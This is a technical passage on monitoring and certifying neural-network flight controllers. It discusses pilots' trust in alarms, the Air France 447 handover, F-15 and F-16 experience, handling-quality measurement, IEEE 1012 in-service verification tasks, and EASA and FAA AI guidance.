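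The finding may not hold for more reliable aids. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* describes a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which the aid was 95 per cent reliable and false alarms did no more harm than misses. That result may not apply to pilots, who have to fly the aircraft while responding to the monitor.

People comply with a monitor when they act on its alarms, and rely on it when they do nothing while it is silent. Schuler and Yang (2022), in *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, combined eight sets of experiments in which people could not check the raw data. Compliance rose by about 8 points for every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, and reliance rose by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in the percentage of silences that were correct.

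A monitor for rare failures can therefore cause both problems at once. Most of its alarms will be false, for the base-rate reasons above, so pilots will hesitate to act on them. Its silences will almost always be correct, so pilots will stop looking for the faults it misses. Designers can reduce the hesitation by reserving the most urgent alarm for conditions that are nearly always real, and they should give that alarm its own sound. The 2024 study *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* makes this point about air traffic control, where frequent false alerts may lead controllers to disregard other alerts with the same sound.

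### The 70 per cent threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to be better than no aid. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid significantly improved or worsened performance, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Later papers still use the result. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, gives a critical range of 70 to 75 per cent.

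Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65 per cent, with a much wider interval of 39 to 72. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

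A more basic problem with using the threshold for flight monitors is that reliability here means the percentage of all responses that are correct, including silence when nothing is wrong. If every quiet second counted as a correct response, a monitor that gives one false alarm in 1,000 hours would be more than 99.999 per cent reliable, even if nine in ten of its alarms were false. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above 65 per cent when they counted all its correct silences and below 65 per cent when they counted none.

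The 70 per cent figure is therefore not a useful acceptance limit for a flight monitor. A better test is to see whether pilots in a simulator handle failures better with the monitor than without it. The failures must be rare enough that the pilots do not expect one on every run. The benefit may be smaller than the monitor's accuracy suggests, because people make poor use even of good aids. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it improves, but their dependence falls increasingly short of what its reliability would justify.

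### A sudden handover: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, concluded in its final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft's automation was conventional, but a neural controller's monitor could easily hand control to the pilots in the same way.

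| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | the aircraft has rolled 8.4 degrees to the right |
| 11 seconds | the pilot who is not flying says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | a correct speed returns to the left-hand display |
| 46 seconds | a continuous stall warning begins |
| 97 seconds | the captain returns from a rest break |
| 100 seconds | the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
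| 263 seconds | the aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning that air no longer flowed smoothly over the wings and they lost much of their lift. The BEA attributes the first excessive pull to startle, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but is less sure why the pilot kept pulling.

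The cockpit messages showed that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the flight control law had changed, but none identified the cause, which was unreliable airspeed. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, which neither pilot ever mentioned.

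Mode awareness means knowing which functions the automation is currently performing. On Air France Flight 447, the control law changed to one that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. One pilot read out the change, but the pilot who was flying may not have understood what it meant. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, also disappeared and came back in a different mode, which guided the pilot towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out this change. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, thinks it likely that the bars influenced the pilot's inputs.

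The stall warning had a particularly harmful flaw that made the correct response, lowering the nose, appear to the crew to cause the alarm. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped, so the wrong response appeared to work.

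This is one accident with several causes, so it cannot show how much a better display would have helped. But the BEA found that other crews had reacted in similar ways. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings had thought it surprising and irrelevant. Three rules for a neural controller's monitor follow from the case: it should display the cause of a handover when it has identified one, keep the current mode in view until the pilot acknowledges it, and never display missing data in a way that suggests there is no danger.

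### How much time and how large a jolt

Hobbs and Li distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves every action, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. The F-15's networks updated 80 times a second, so a pilot could only be on the loop. To decide whether the pilot can also serve as the backup controller, a designer can add up the time the pilot needs:

$$t_{needed} = t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{act} + t_{recover}$$

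Suppose these take 1, 4, 1 and 3 seconds. The pilot then needs 9 seconds of warning, and the monitor must act without the pilot on any fault that leaves less time. Even with 9 seconds, something must keep the aircraft steady for the first 6. If the A330 had kept rolling at its initial rate for 6 seconds, it would have reached 25 degrees of bank. If the backup controller can fly the aircraft, it should therefore stabilise it first and then let the pilot take over.

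The handover itself can also disturb the aircraft. According to Larson and colleagues, the F-15's pilot required that this disengagement transient change the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, and the normal acceleration (along the pilot's spine) by no more than 2 g, from trimmed flight. The sideways limit may have been much tighter because pilots often feel several g along the spine in a turn but seldom much sideways.

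The second limit allows a peak of 3 g from level flight. In the simulated hardovers described earlier, the floating limiter kept the aircraft within that limit and the sideways acceleration below 0.25 g. Without the limiter, it reached 2.5 g with the canard failure and 1.75 g with the jammed stabilator. When a pilot disengaged a healthy network in the simulator, the normal acceleration did not change measurably in any of the six cases tested.

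A handover can be difficult even when disengaging the network causes only a small jolt. Suppose a network has learned to cancel the roll that a jammed stabilator causes whenever the pilot pulls back. If the monitor disengages the network in steady flight, the pilot may feel nothing, but the aircraft will roll unexpectedly at the next pull. Engineers should therefore measure the transient during manoeuvres as well as in steady flight, and continue the test until the pilot has made several control inputs.

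### What to announce, and to whom

Airliner cockpits divide alerts into three levels. A warning, usually red, calls for immediate attention and action. A caution, usually amber, calls for immediate attention and action soon afterwards. An advisory informs the crew of a condition that may need action later. The level should depend on what the pilot has to do, which may differ from how serious the fault is for the network. The table applies this rule to a neural flight controller with a backup.

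| Event | What the monitor does alone | Alert to the pilot | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network's command briefly reaches its limit | holds the command and pauses learning | none | none, but the monitor records the event |
| the network's confidence stays low | restricts the network's authority | advisory | network limited, and in which axis |
| the aircraft approaches the edge of the operating domain | prepares to switch | caution | which limit, and which way to turn back |
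| the network fails and the backup is flying normally | switches to the backup | caution | network off, the cause, and any lost protection |
| the network fails and the backup cannot hold the aircraft | selects the best remaining controller | warning | the action the pilot must take now |
| the monitor stops receiving valid data | switches to the backup if that is safe | caution | monitoring lost |

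Explanations can help people use automation better. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of explanation for an automated adviser. People who saw the fuller explanation correctly accepted its advice 94 per cent of the time, and the others did so 88 per cent of the time. With the fuller explanation, a less reliable adviser did not significantly lower this rate. But the fuller explanation did not make people better overall at rejecting wrong advice. A pilot in a sudden handover has less time to read than the people in this study, so the first message should probably be a few words long, with the details on another page.

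Test engineers on the ground have more time and more screens than pilots. In the F-15's control room, when the aircraft exceeded a flight limit, that limit turned red on the display and latched, staying red until the pilot cycled a switch in the cockpit. Without latching, engineers could miss a violation that lasted a tenth of a second. The display also kept the highest and lowest commands from the network, and engineers could scroll back through the charts to find an event they had missed. A captain who returned to the cockpit in the middle of an emergency could use a similar record.

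Larson and colleagues reserved flashing for problems that needed an immediate response. An aircraft fault code flashed so that an engineer would open the page that explained it. A flashing indicator also showed when a page had stopped receiving new data, so that nobody would mistake frozen data for steady readings. Larson and colleagues call the displays very effective but report no test of how quickly or how often engineers noticed a fault.

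### What the F-16's collision-avoidance system adds

Pilots have accepted the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, even though it takes control from them and they generally dislike losing it. Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft between autumn 2014 and 2023, and they draw six design principles from it.

The pilot must be able to understand the system's response. The recovery manoeuvre is always the same, so the pilot knows what is happening as soon as it starts. A backup controller for a neural network should be equally predictable. The system must also avoid nuisance interventions, which is why it acts so late. Hobbs and Li add that it should explain enough to be clear without distracting the pilot or encouraging too much trust.

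Another principle is the agreed order of requirements described earlier. The designers also built in hardware and software checks on every manoeuvre request. Hobbs and Li doubt that the usual redundancy would be enough for AI, which can fail in unusual ways. Finally, the acceptable risk should be adjustable for each mission. The F-15's two test envelopes were a simple version of this.

The system can act late because it flies the whole recovery itself, so the pilot doesn't need time to respond. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. A neural controller's monitor can work this way only if its backup can still fly the aircraft when it takes over.

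Pilots' acceptance is also easily lost. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch such a system off. The number of lives saved does not account for the harm done by needless interventions, so a designer would have to measure that separately.

### Measuring how the aircraft handles

Even if a network never triggers its monitor, the pilot may find the aircraft hard to fly. On the Cooper-Harper scale, a test pilot first decides whether the aircraft was controllable, then whether the task was possible with a tolerable workload, and then whether the aircraft needs improvement. The answers lead to a group of ratings, from which the pilot picks a number:

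- **1 to 3:** satisfactory without improvement.
- **4 to 6:** good enough for the task, but with faults that deserve correction.
- **7 to 9:** controllable, but not good enough for the task.
- **10:** the pilot loses control.

The groups correspond roughly to Levels 1, 2 and 3 in US military specifications, which require Level 1 handling in the normal operating envelope but allow Levels 2 and 3 in more extreme conditions. The F-15's average rating of 5 with a jammed stabilator was still in the middle group. However, the pilot whose rating went from 4 to 7 with the network on could no longer do the task adequately.

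These ratings are subjective, and a monitor cannot collect them during an emergency, so NASA looked for measurements that could replace them. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues proposed sending estimates of handling quality to whoever plans the rest of the flight, which on the F-15 meant the pilot. A pilot who knows that the aircraft will respond sluggishly can choose a longer runway and a gentler approach.

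The method approximates the complicated aircraft, with its controller and network, by a simple one whose handling engineers already understand. This is a low-order equivalent model. For pitch it is

$$\frac{q(s)}{\delta(s)} = \frac{K\,(s + L_\alpha)\,e^{-\tau s}}{s^2 + 2\zeta\omega s + \omega^2}$$

where $q$ is the pitch rate, $\delta$ the stick position and $s$ a variable that represents frequency. $K$ sets the strength of the response, and $L_\alpha$ describes how quickly lift grows with the angle of attack. The other three parameters, which matter most to the pilot, are the natural frequency $\omega$, the damping ratio $\zeta$ and the delay $\tau$ from the earlier comparison of a healthy and a damaged F-15.

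Gupta and colleagues fitted the model in four steps:

1. A pilot moved the stick back and forth, at a range of frequencies.
2. A Fourier transform separated the recordings of the stick and the pitch rate into frequencies. The ratio between them showed how strongly and how late the aircraft responded at each frequency.
3. The engineers adjusted the parameters by hand until the model's response matched the aircraft's.
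4. They compared the result with the limits in the military standard.

One of these limits applies to the control anticipation parameter, the aircraft's initial pitch acceleration divided by the eventual change in g. If it is too low, the aircraft seems sluggish at first and the pilot may pull too hard. The undamaged F-15 was within Level 1. The parameter is proportional to the square of the natural frequency, so the drop in frequency after damage, from 2.9 to 2.02 radians per second, would cut it by about half if the lift characteristics stayed the same.

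That estimate is uncertain because the model fitted the damaged aircraft less well, even after the network had finished learning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that effects too complicated for the simple model are significant when a network is adapting. A monitor could report the poor fit as a sign that its handling estimate is unreliable.

A pitch model also omits the other axes, so it would not show the roll that a pitch command causes when a stabilator is jammed. Gupta and colleagues list such cross-axis responses and the disturbance at the moment of failure as separate criteria. In their simulations of canard failures, the network clearly reduced that disturbance when the canards moved the wrong way, but made no visible difference to how the aircraft then responded to the stick. A single handling score would hide the difference between these results.

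The measurement also takes time. The graphs go down to 0.1 radians per second, where one cycle lasts 63 seconds. Near the natural frequency a cycle lasts about 3 seconds, so a rough estimate might be possible soon after a failure. But a network that keeps learning could change the aircraft's response while the monitor is measuring it.

### The network as a fallible operator

Hobbs and Li's diagram of run-time assurance uses the same box for a human pilot and a neural network. The monitor cannot inspect the inner workings of either controller, so it checks what they do. Aviation already manages pilots through licences, regular proficiency checks and supervision, and some of these practices also apply to networks.

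A network's approval should specify the aircraft and operating domain it covers, just as a pilot's licence limits what the pilot may fly. The captain of Air France 447, for example, needed separate ratings for the A330 and the closely related A340. A similar requirement for networks might have prompted someone to ask whether the F-15's fixed network had been trained on an aircraft with the right nozzles.

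Pilot proficiency checks apply in part to neural network controllers. Engineers can give a fixed network thousands of identical simulator tests, including crashes, and its performance will not decline through fatigue or forgetting. An online-learning network can forget its training, so it would need new checks whenever its weights changed substantially. Retraining can also damage a network's earlier abilities, whereas a pilot normally keeps earlier skills after a refresher course.

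The main difficulty is that engineers can infer less from a network's passed check than from a pilot's. An examiner who sees a pilot land well in crosswinds of 10 and 20 knots can reasonably expect a good landing at 15, because people tend to perform similarly in similar situations. A network may behave very differently after a small change in its input. For example, a small patch of dirt in one part of the image could make NASA's runway-tracking network steer badly. Engineers therefore need far more test cases for a network, or a proof that covers the cases in between.

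Even human pilots can be qualified and still be unprepared for an emergency. All the pilots of Air France 447 held the required licences and ratings. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they knew a stall was coming. The BEA found that this training had not prepared them for an unexpected stall warning in cruise. Similarly, if a network's tests repeat the scenarios on which engineers trained it, they don't show how it will handle unexpected ones.

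A neural network can be supervised much more closely than a human crew. The BEA reports that French inspectors made about 80 inspections a year for Air France's 350,000 flights, or about one for every 4,400 flights. Crews also knew what inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly. A monitor can record every command a network gives on every flight, so an airline doesn't have to judge the network from a small sample.

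But a network lacks some of the safeguards that supervision of people depends on. A co-pilot can ask what the other pilot intends, although on Air France 447 neither pilot made his intentions clear. A typical flight network outputs only commands. A second pilot also has different training and habits, whereas a second copy of the network has the same faults. While one pilot's misunderstanding of stalls affects that pilot's flights, a fault in a network's weights affects every aircraft that uses them. A correction can also reach the whole fleet.

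A licence also works partly because its holder can lose it, which gives pilots reasons to report their mistakes and prepare for checks. Withdrawing a network's approval only stops people from using it. Hobbs and Li argue that treating AI as if it had human qualities, such as ethical behaviour, creates unrealistic expectations, and that the realistic aim is safe use of the system, from design through to operation. Responsibility then stays with the engineers who choose the network's limits, the organisation that operates it and the people who review its record.

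## Verification and validation during operation under IEEE 1012 and aviation rules

An onboard monitor protects one aircraft for the next few seconds. In the operation process of IEEE Standard 1012, people review how a system performs in service over weeks or years, then decide whether the earlier verification and validation still apply.

Run-time monitoring and review can't replace each other. A review can't save an aircraft during a hardover, and a monitor can handle every alarm correctly while nobody notices that most of the alarms come from one airport. Before Air France 447, other crews had also lost their airspeed readings, but only someone who compared those flights could see how crews tended to react.

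For such a review, a useful record of each alarm contains its time, the measured value and the limit, the signals for some seconds before and after, the versions of the network and the monitor, and what the aircraft did next. Reviewers also need the hours flown in each condition to calculate alarm rates, and samples from uneventful flights because alarm records alone don't show the failures that the monitor missed.

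### The five operation tasks

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005) lists five tasks for the operation process. It covers software in general, so the table adds the monitor records that would support each task for a neural flight controller.

| Task | Monitor records | Question | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluation of new constraints | domain alarms by route, season and aircraft, with hours flown | does the fleet fly in conditions that the verification plan left out? | extend the plan, or keep the network out of those conditions |
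| operating procedures evaluation | crew responses to alarms, manual disengagements, resets | do crews use the network as its requirements assume? | change the procedure or the training |
| hazard analysis | switches to the backup controller, and the margin left after each | has operation created a hazard that the analysis does not list? | add a limit, or suspend the network in one phase of flight |
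| security analysis | failed checksums, sensor data that contradict an independent source | could somebody have altered the software or its data? | isolate the aircraft and restore tested software |
| risk analysis | rates of alarms, late alarms and unalarmed failures | do failures occur as often as the safety case assumed? | accept, reduce or stop the operation |

A new constraint can be a new operational requirement, new equipment or a change in the environment. The task is to check whether the verification and validation plan still applies, because it may no longer apply even if nothing has gone wrong. An operator planning a new route knows the runways and the usual weather before the first flight, so it should make this check without waiting for the monitor's alarms.

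Data from service can replace guesses in the risk analysis. The earlier risk model assumed that the network fails dangerously 100 times per million flight hours, which would mean 5 failures in 50,000 hours. If the records show 12, the assumption is probably wrong, because at the assumed rate 12 or more failures would occur in only about one in 180 such periods. At the observed rate of 240 per million hours, the model's estimate for the medium threshold rises from 4.0 accidents per million hours to about 8.2, even though the monitor would have performed exactly as its designers expected.

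None of the five tasks requires an onboard monitor. IEEE lists performance monitoring, the routine collection of data on how software performs in service, only as an optional task. Its examples include database transaction rates, processor load and network traffic. The example closest to a flight monitor is a check that a system's critical outputs arrive on schedule and within their expected range. A team that carried out the required tasks with other evidence could therefore conform to the 2004 edition without a monitor on its neural controller.

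Monitor records can still enter the process through the risk analysis, which takes "operation problem reports" as one of its inputs, and through a separate maintenance task that takes anomaly reports. A team that relies on a monitor should also add performance monitoring to its own plan, which the standard permits. Another optional task, post-installation validation, periodically tests software that might become corrupted against known results, and it suits a neural controller well. The checksum on the weights and the preflight test with a false dangerous reading, both described earlier, would count as tests of this kind.

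### Anomalies, repeated tasks and integrity levels

The maintenance process applies once something has to change. Its anomaly evaluation assesses the effect of problems that appear in operation. For a monitored network, reviewers first have to identify the problem. If the monitor switches to the backup controller because the model error was too large, the network may have given a bad command, a sensor may have failed, the aircraft may have been damaged, or the limit may be too tight. Each cause needs a different repair, so reviewers who close every case with "the monitor worked as designed" will not learn what to fix. The F-15's pitch limit also worked as designed in the simulated hardover, but the aircraft still reached 10.5 g.

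Task iteration means repeating earlier verification and validation tasks after a change, to confirm that the change works and has no unintended effects. The plan has to state how the team will decide which tasks to repeat. According to IEEE, the criteria may include the size of the change, the integrity level, and the effects on budget and schedule. For conventional software, engineers can often trace a change to the few functions that depend on it. Retraining a network may change all its weights at once, so it is much harder to justify repeating only some of the tasks.

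The integrity level determines which tasks are required. In the standard's example scheme, level 4 covers software whose failure has grave consequences, such as loss of life, that cannot be mitigated. Level 3 covers serious consequences that can be at least partly mitigated. Level 2 covers minor consequences, and level 1 covers negligible ones.

| Minimum task | Integrity levels |
|---|---|
| task iteration | 1 to 4 |
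| evaluation of new constraints, anomaly evaluation | 2 to 4 |
| operating procedures, hazard, security and risk analysis in operation | 3 and 4 |

The level also affects how thorough the work must be. A hazard analysis at level 4 might examine failures module by module in a formal document, while one at level 3 may consider only significant failures as part of an ordinary design review.

Suppose a team lowers the network from level 3 to level 2 by arguing that the monitor and backup controller make a network failure harmless. Four of the five operation tasks are then no longer compulsory for the network, including the hazard and risk analyses that would show whether that argument still holds. A team that lowers the level for this reason should still perform those four tasks.

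### What the current edition changed

Since its 2012 edition, IEEE 1012 has applied to whole systems and hardware as well as to software. This wider scope suits run-time assurance, because a monitor depends on sensors, a switch and a computer as well as on its code.

The scope of the current edition, which the IEEE board approved in November 2024, differs from that of the 2016 edition mainly in structure. According to IEEE, the 2016 edition listed seven groups of processes, three of which (implementation, support and reuse) applied only to software. The new scope lists four groups that cover systems, software and hardware together: agreement, organisational project-enabling, technical management and technical processes. IEEE probably regrouped the processes to match newer standards for life-cycle processes. ANSI, the American standards institute, links the 2016 edition to a 2015 system standard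 and a 2008 software standard, while the current edition refers to their successors from 2023 and 2017.

The 2024 edition of IEEE 1012 keeps the essentials for a monitored network. It still defines minimum tasks for four integrity levels and covers operation, maintenance and retirement. But a plan must now use that edition's task names and level assignments to conform. The mapping from records to questions can carry over, because the questions don't depend on how the standard groups its processes.

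### NASA's framework and the guide for neural networks

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) adapts IEEE 1012 for verification and validation by people outside the development team. It sets objectives but lets each project choose the tasks that meet them. During operation and maintenance, reviewers must ensure that the project understands and deals with anomalies, new constraints and changes in the operating environment. Other objectives cover operating procedures, training documents, readiness for deployment and new security risks.

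Training documents are especially important for a monitor. NASA wants them to give operators adequate guidance and to match the system's design. If a software update changes the backup controller from unlatched to latched, a manual that still describes the network as resuming control within seconds fails this objective, even if both programs are correct.

The framework also has three questions for every analysis: whether the software will do what it should, refrain from doing what it should not, and respond as expected in adverse conditions. Monitor records are mostly useful for answering the last two. They are weak evidence on the first because a network can fly badly without exceeding any limit, as the pilots' ratings of the F-15 showed.

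NASA also differs in how it decides where to concentrate its effort. The IEEE example scheme grades software by the consequences of failure and the possibility of mitigation, while NASA uses impact and likelihood and repeats the assessment during the project. Service records can therefore directly raise a component's priority. In the example where the team expected 5 failures and recorded 12, the impact of a failure is unchanged but its likelihood has more than doubled.

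None of NASA's operation objectives is specific to neural networks. *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), which NASA commissioned, follows the processes, activities and tasks of IEEE 1012 and adds methods that suit neural networks, so a team can use it as a cross-reference beside the standard. This approach is still useful because a change to the training data or the weights can alter a controller's behaviour without any change to its code. However, the guide predates the editions of IEEE 1012 that cover whole systems, as well as the verification tools and most of the detectors described earlier, so a team should take its methods from newer work.

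### Is learning in flight a software change?

A note in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 states that "software changes are maintenance activities", and the standard treats each modification as a development project with its own verification and validation. That is sensible for updates that engineers install on the ground. But the F-15's networks could change their weights 80 times a second, and no online-learning network could conform if each of those changes counted as maintenance.

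NASA's definition of software includes data that the software uses directly and that affect its behaviour, so it covers a neural network's weights.

But ordinary flight controllers also contain numbers that change in flight. The F-15's conventional feedback loop kept an accumulated total of the error, which affected every command. A change in that total would not count as a software change, because engineers design and test the loop with the total varying. It is therefore better to ask whether verification before flight covered all the values a number can take than whether the number changes in flight.

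By this test, learning is part of normal operation if engineers have verified the learning rule, proved the required properties for every set of weights within certain bounds, and set the monitor to enforce those bounds. The pitch network described earlier, whose correction could never exceed 3.5, meets the second condition for one property, the size of the correction. If a weight leaves its bounds, the verification no longer covers the network. The monitor should then disengage the network, and the event should go to anomaly evaluation.

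Once the aircraft lands, however, keeping the learned weights for the next flight is a decision to release a new version of the controller, and the maintenance process should apply to it. Suppose a weight grows by 0.01 a minute, like the hypothetical one described earlier, and its limit is 0.5. In a 40-minute flight it reaches 0.4. If the system restores the tested weights before each flight, the weight stays below its limit on flights of this length. If the system keeps the learned weights, the weight reaches its limit 10 minutes into the next flight. The maintenance process applies even more clearly to copying learned weights to other aircraft, since a correction that one aircraft learned for its own damage could harm the others.

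A review also requires a record of what the network had learned at each moment. The F-15's pitch network has seven weights, and recording them at 4 bytes each, 80 times a second, takes about 8 megabytes an hour. A network with 9,000 weights would need about 10 gigabytes an hour at the same rate. Engineers could instead store the starting weights and all the inputs and repeat the learning on the ground, but the ground computer would have to reproduce the flight computer's rounding exactly.

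A regulator may not accept this interpretation of the standard. In Europe, the question may not arise at first for safety-related systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* cites EASA as saying that its proposed AI framework would initially prevent adaptive or continuous learning in such systems.

### A fleet whose alarms triple

A hypothetical example shows how a record of alarms leads to a decision. A fleet flies 2,000 hours a month with a fixed neural network, and its operating-domain monitors raise 12 alarms in one month. The operator then opens a new route, and the monitors raise 36 alarms the next month.

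The operator should already have a rule for when to investigate. If alarms arrive independently at an average of 12 a month, a month with 21 or more will occur by chance only about once in seven years, so 21 is a reasonable trigger, and 36 is far above it. The reviewers then divide the alarms by route and by hours flown.

| Period and route | Flight hours | Domain alarms | Alarms per 1,000 hours |
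|---|---|---|---|
| month before | 2,000 | 12 | 6 |
| month after, old routes | 2,000 | 12 | 6 |
| month after, new route | 400 | 24 | 60 |

The total tripled, but the rate on the new route is ten times the old one, and the rates on the other routes have not changed. A fault in the fleet's software or a bad monitor update would probably have raised the rate on every route.

Next, the reviewers look at which limit the aircraft exceeded. In 20 of the 24 cases, it was the crosswind limit on approach. The network is approved for crosswinds up to 20 knots, but the afternoon sea breeze at the new airport often reaches 27 knots. Each time the crosswind exceeded 20 knots, the monitor switched to the backup controller, which landed the aircraft safely. The other four alarms have various causes, and two or three of them would have occurred at the old rate anyway.

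Safe landings by the backup controller are no evidence about the network, so they do not show that the crosswind limit is too cautious and should be raised. The seconds before each switch are more informative, because the network was still flying. Suppose that the difference between the predicted and measured motion was small in 17 cases, but in three it had risen above 90 per cent of its permitted limit while the crosswind was still between 17 and 20 knots. That suggests the network was close to its limits inside its approved domain, and that the crosswind limit may be too high.

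The five operation tasks then give the reviewers the following results:

- **New constraints.** The verification plan stops at 20 knots and the new route does not, so the plan no longer covers the operation.
- **Operating procedures.** In five cases the crew re-engaged the network during a lull, and the next gust caused a second switch. The manual does not forbid this.
- **Hazards.** Some of the switches happened within 200 feet of the runway, where the crew had little time to deal with a disengagement transient.
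- **Security.** The monitor calculates the crosswind partly from satellite navigation, so a false signal could create an alarm or hide one. The airport's own wind measurements agree with the records, which makes tampering unlikely.
- **Risk.** Twenty switches in 400 hours is one every 20 hours. If one in 1,000 leads to an accident, as the earlier model assumed for needless interventions, the switches alone would cause 50 accidents per million hours.

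The last figure is more than ten times the earlier model's total for the medium threshold, even though every switch followed the written limit. The quickest remedy is for crews to use the backup controller for the whole approach, from the first week, whenever the forecast crosswind exceeds 17 knots, and not to re-engage the network before landing. This reduces availability somewhat but removes most of the handovers close to the ground.

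Over the following months, engineers test the existing network in simulated crosswinds from 15 to 30 knots. They can raise the limit if the network performs well, and otherwise lower it permanently or retrain the network. Changing even one limit changes the monitor's software, so it also goes through the maintenance process.

Reviewers should examine a sudden fall in alarms just as closely. If the fleet had recorded no domain alarms in the month after the route opened, they should have suspected that the monitors had stopped working, because a count of zero is almost impossible by chance when the average is at least 12.

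### Deciding whether to retrain

The fleet's new data could be useful for retraining because they come from conditions in which the network lacks experience, but the records have to be suitable for training. Records made after each switch show what the backup controller did, so a network trained on them would imitate that controller, including its weaknesses. Records from around the time of an alarm also overrepresent unusual flights, and a network trained mainly on them may get worse at ordinary ones. Engineers would need to add flights from the old routes and set some recordings aside for testing before training begins.

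The monitor also depends on the old network. A novelty detector fitted to the old training data would still flag every strong crosswind after retraining, even if the new network handled them well. The limit on model error may also have to change, because it came from a proof about the old controller. The retrained network has therefore not been tested in combination with the unchanged monitor, and task iteration should cover both.

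Before the new network takes control, it can run beside the old one without authority over the control surfaces, as the learning network did in the F-15's open-loop flights of 2003. This exposes it to real gusts and sensor noise at little risk. Engineers still need simulation and test flights to learn how the aircraft would respond to the new network's commands.

After release, engineers can use the same records to check whether the decision was right. Suppose the retrained network is approved up to 30 knots and the new route produces no crosswind alarms in its first 400 hours. The alarm rate is then below 7.5 per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 50 before. The lack of alarms shows that the aircraft now stays inside its approved domain, but engineers must examine the model errors and the landings themselves to determine whether the network flies well there.

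### What regulators and standards bodies want in service

Many aviation rules on failures in service already apply to an aircraft with a neural controller. In the United States, for example, the holder of an aircraft's design approval must report flight-control malfunctions that interfere with normal control. A domain alarm that the backup controller handles smoothly may not count as such a malfunction. Most monitor records would then stay with the operator unless the approval requires the operator to share them.

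Regulators have begun to write more specific expectations. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants in early discussions how they will detect and manage six things after deployment: declining performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour. These suggestions are not legal requirements. Data drift is a gradual shift in the inputs away from the data used in development. The hypothetical crosswinds are an abrupt version, which a domain monitor detects well. Declining performance is harder to detect because someone has to know what the correct output would have been.

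EASA's formal rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a general framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Halldale reports that the framework would initially limit how critical an AI function may be. That limit could exclude a neural controller with full authority over an airliner, even with a run-time monitor.

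Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's list of its recent work for the conference in September 2026 included the first notice but not the second. It also included Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, dated 3 June 2026, on which EASA invited comments until 12 August. The previous issue, from March 2024, gave guidance for AI that assists people and for AI that acts under human oversight. A network that a pilot supervises, like the F-15's, would probably belong to the second group. An interceptor drone that flies itself would come under the next level, advanced automation.

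The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, is also unfinished. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, are writing it through a joint AI committee they formed in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

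ED-324 may leave a gap for flight control. The interceptor drone and the simulated Cessna Citation both have controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward instead of from labelled examples. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for this method, with a target date of 30 June 2027. A developer who starts now has to propose an approach to the regulator before that report is available.

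The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, much as the F-15 programme separated its two types of network. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods of approval, so an applicant cannot show compliance by following it. The FAA has also discussed the joint standard with the standard's developers, and the June 2026 target comes from slides they presented at an FAA meeting.

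### How much credit a monitor earns

A developer who adds a monitor hopes to do less verification and validation work on the network. IEEE 1012 allows this in principle, because design features can lower a component's integrity level. A network belongs at level 4 if its failure could kill people and nothing is in place to prevent that. An effective monitor and backup controller make mitigation possible, which supports an argument for level 3.

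The monitor, switch and backup controller, however, must now prevent a network failure from causing an accident, so they take on level 4. Under IEEE 1012, a software system has the highest level of any of its parts, so the whole system stays at level 4. The benefit is that the most rigorous work moves from a network that engineers can hardly analyse to simpler components that they can analyse.

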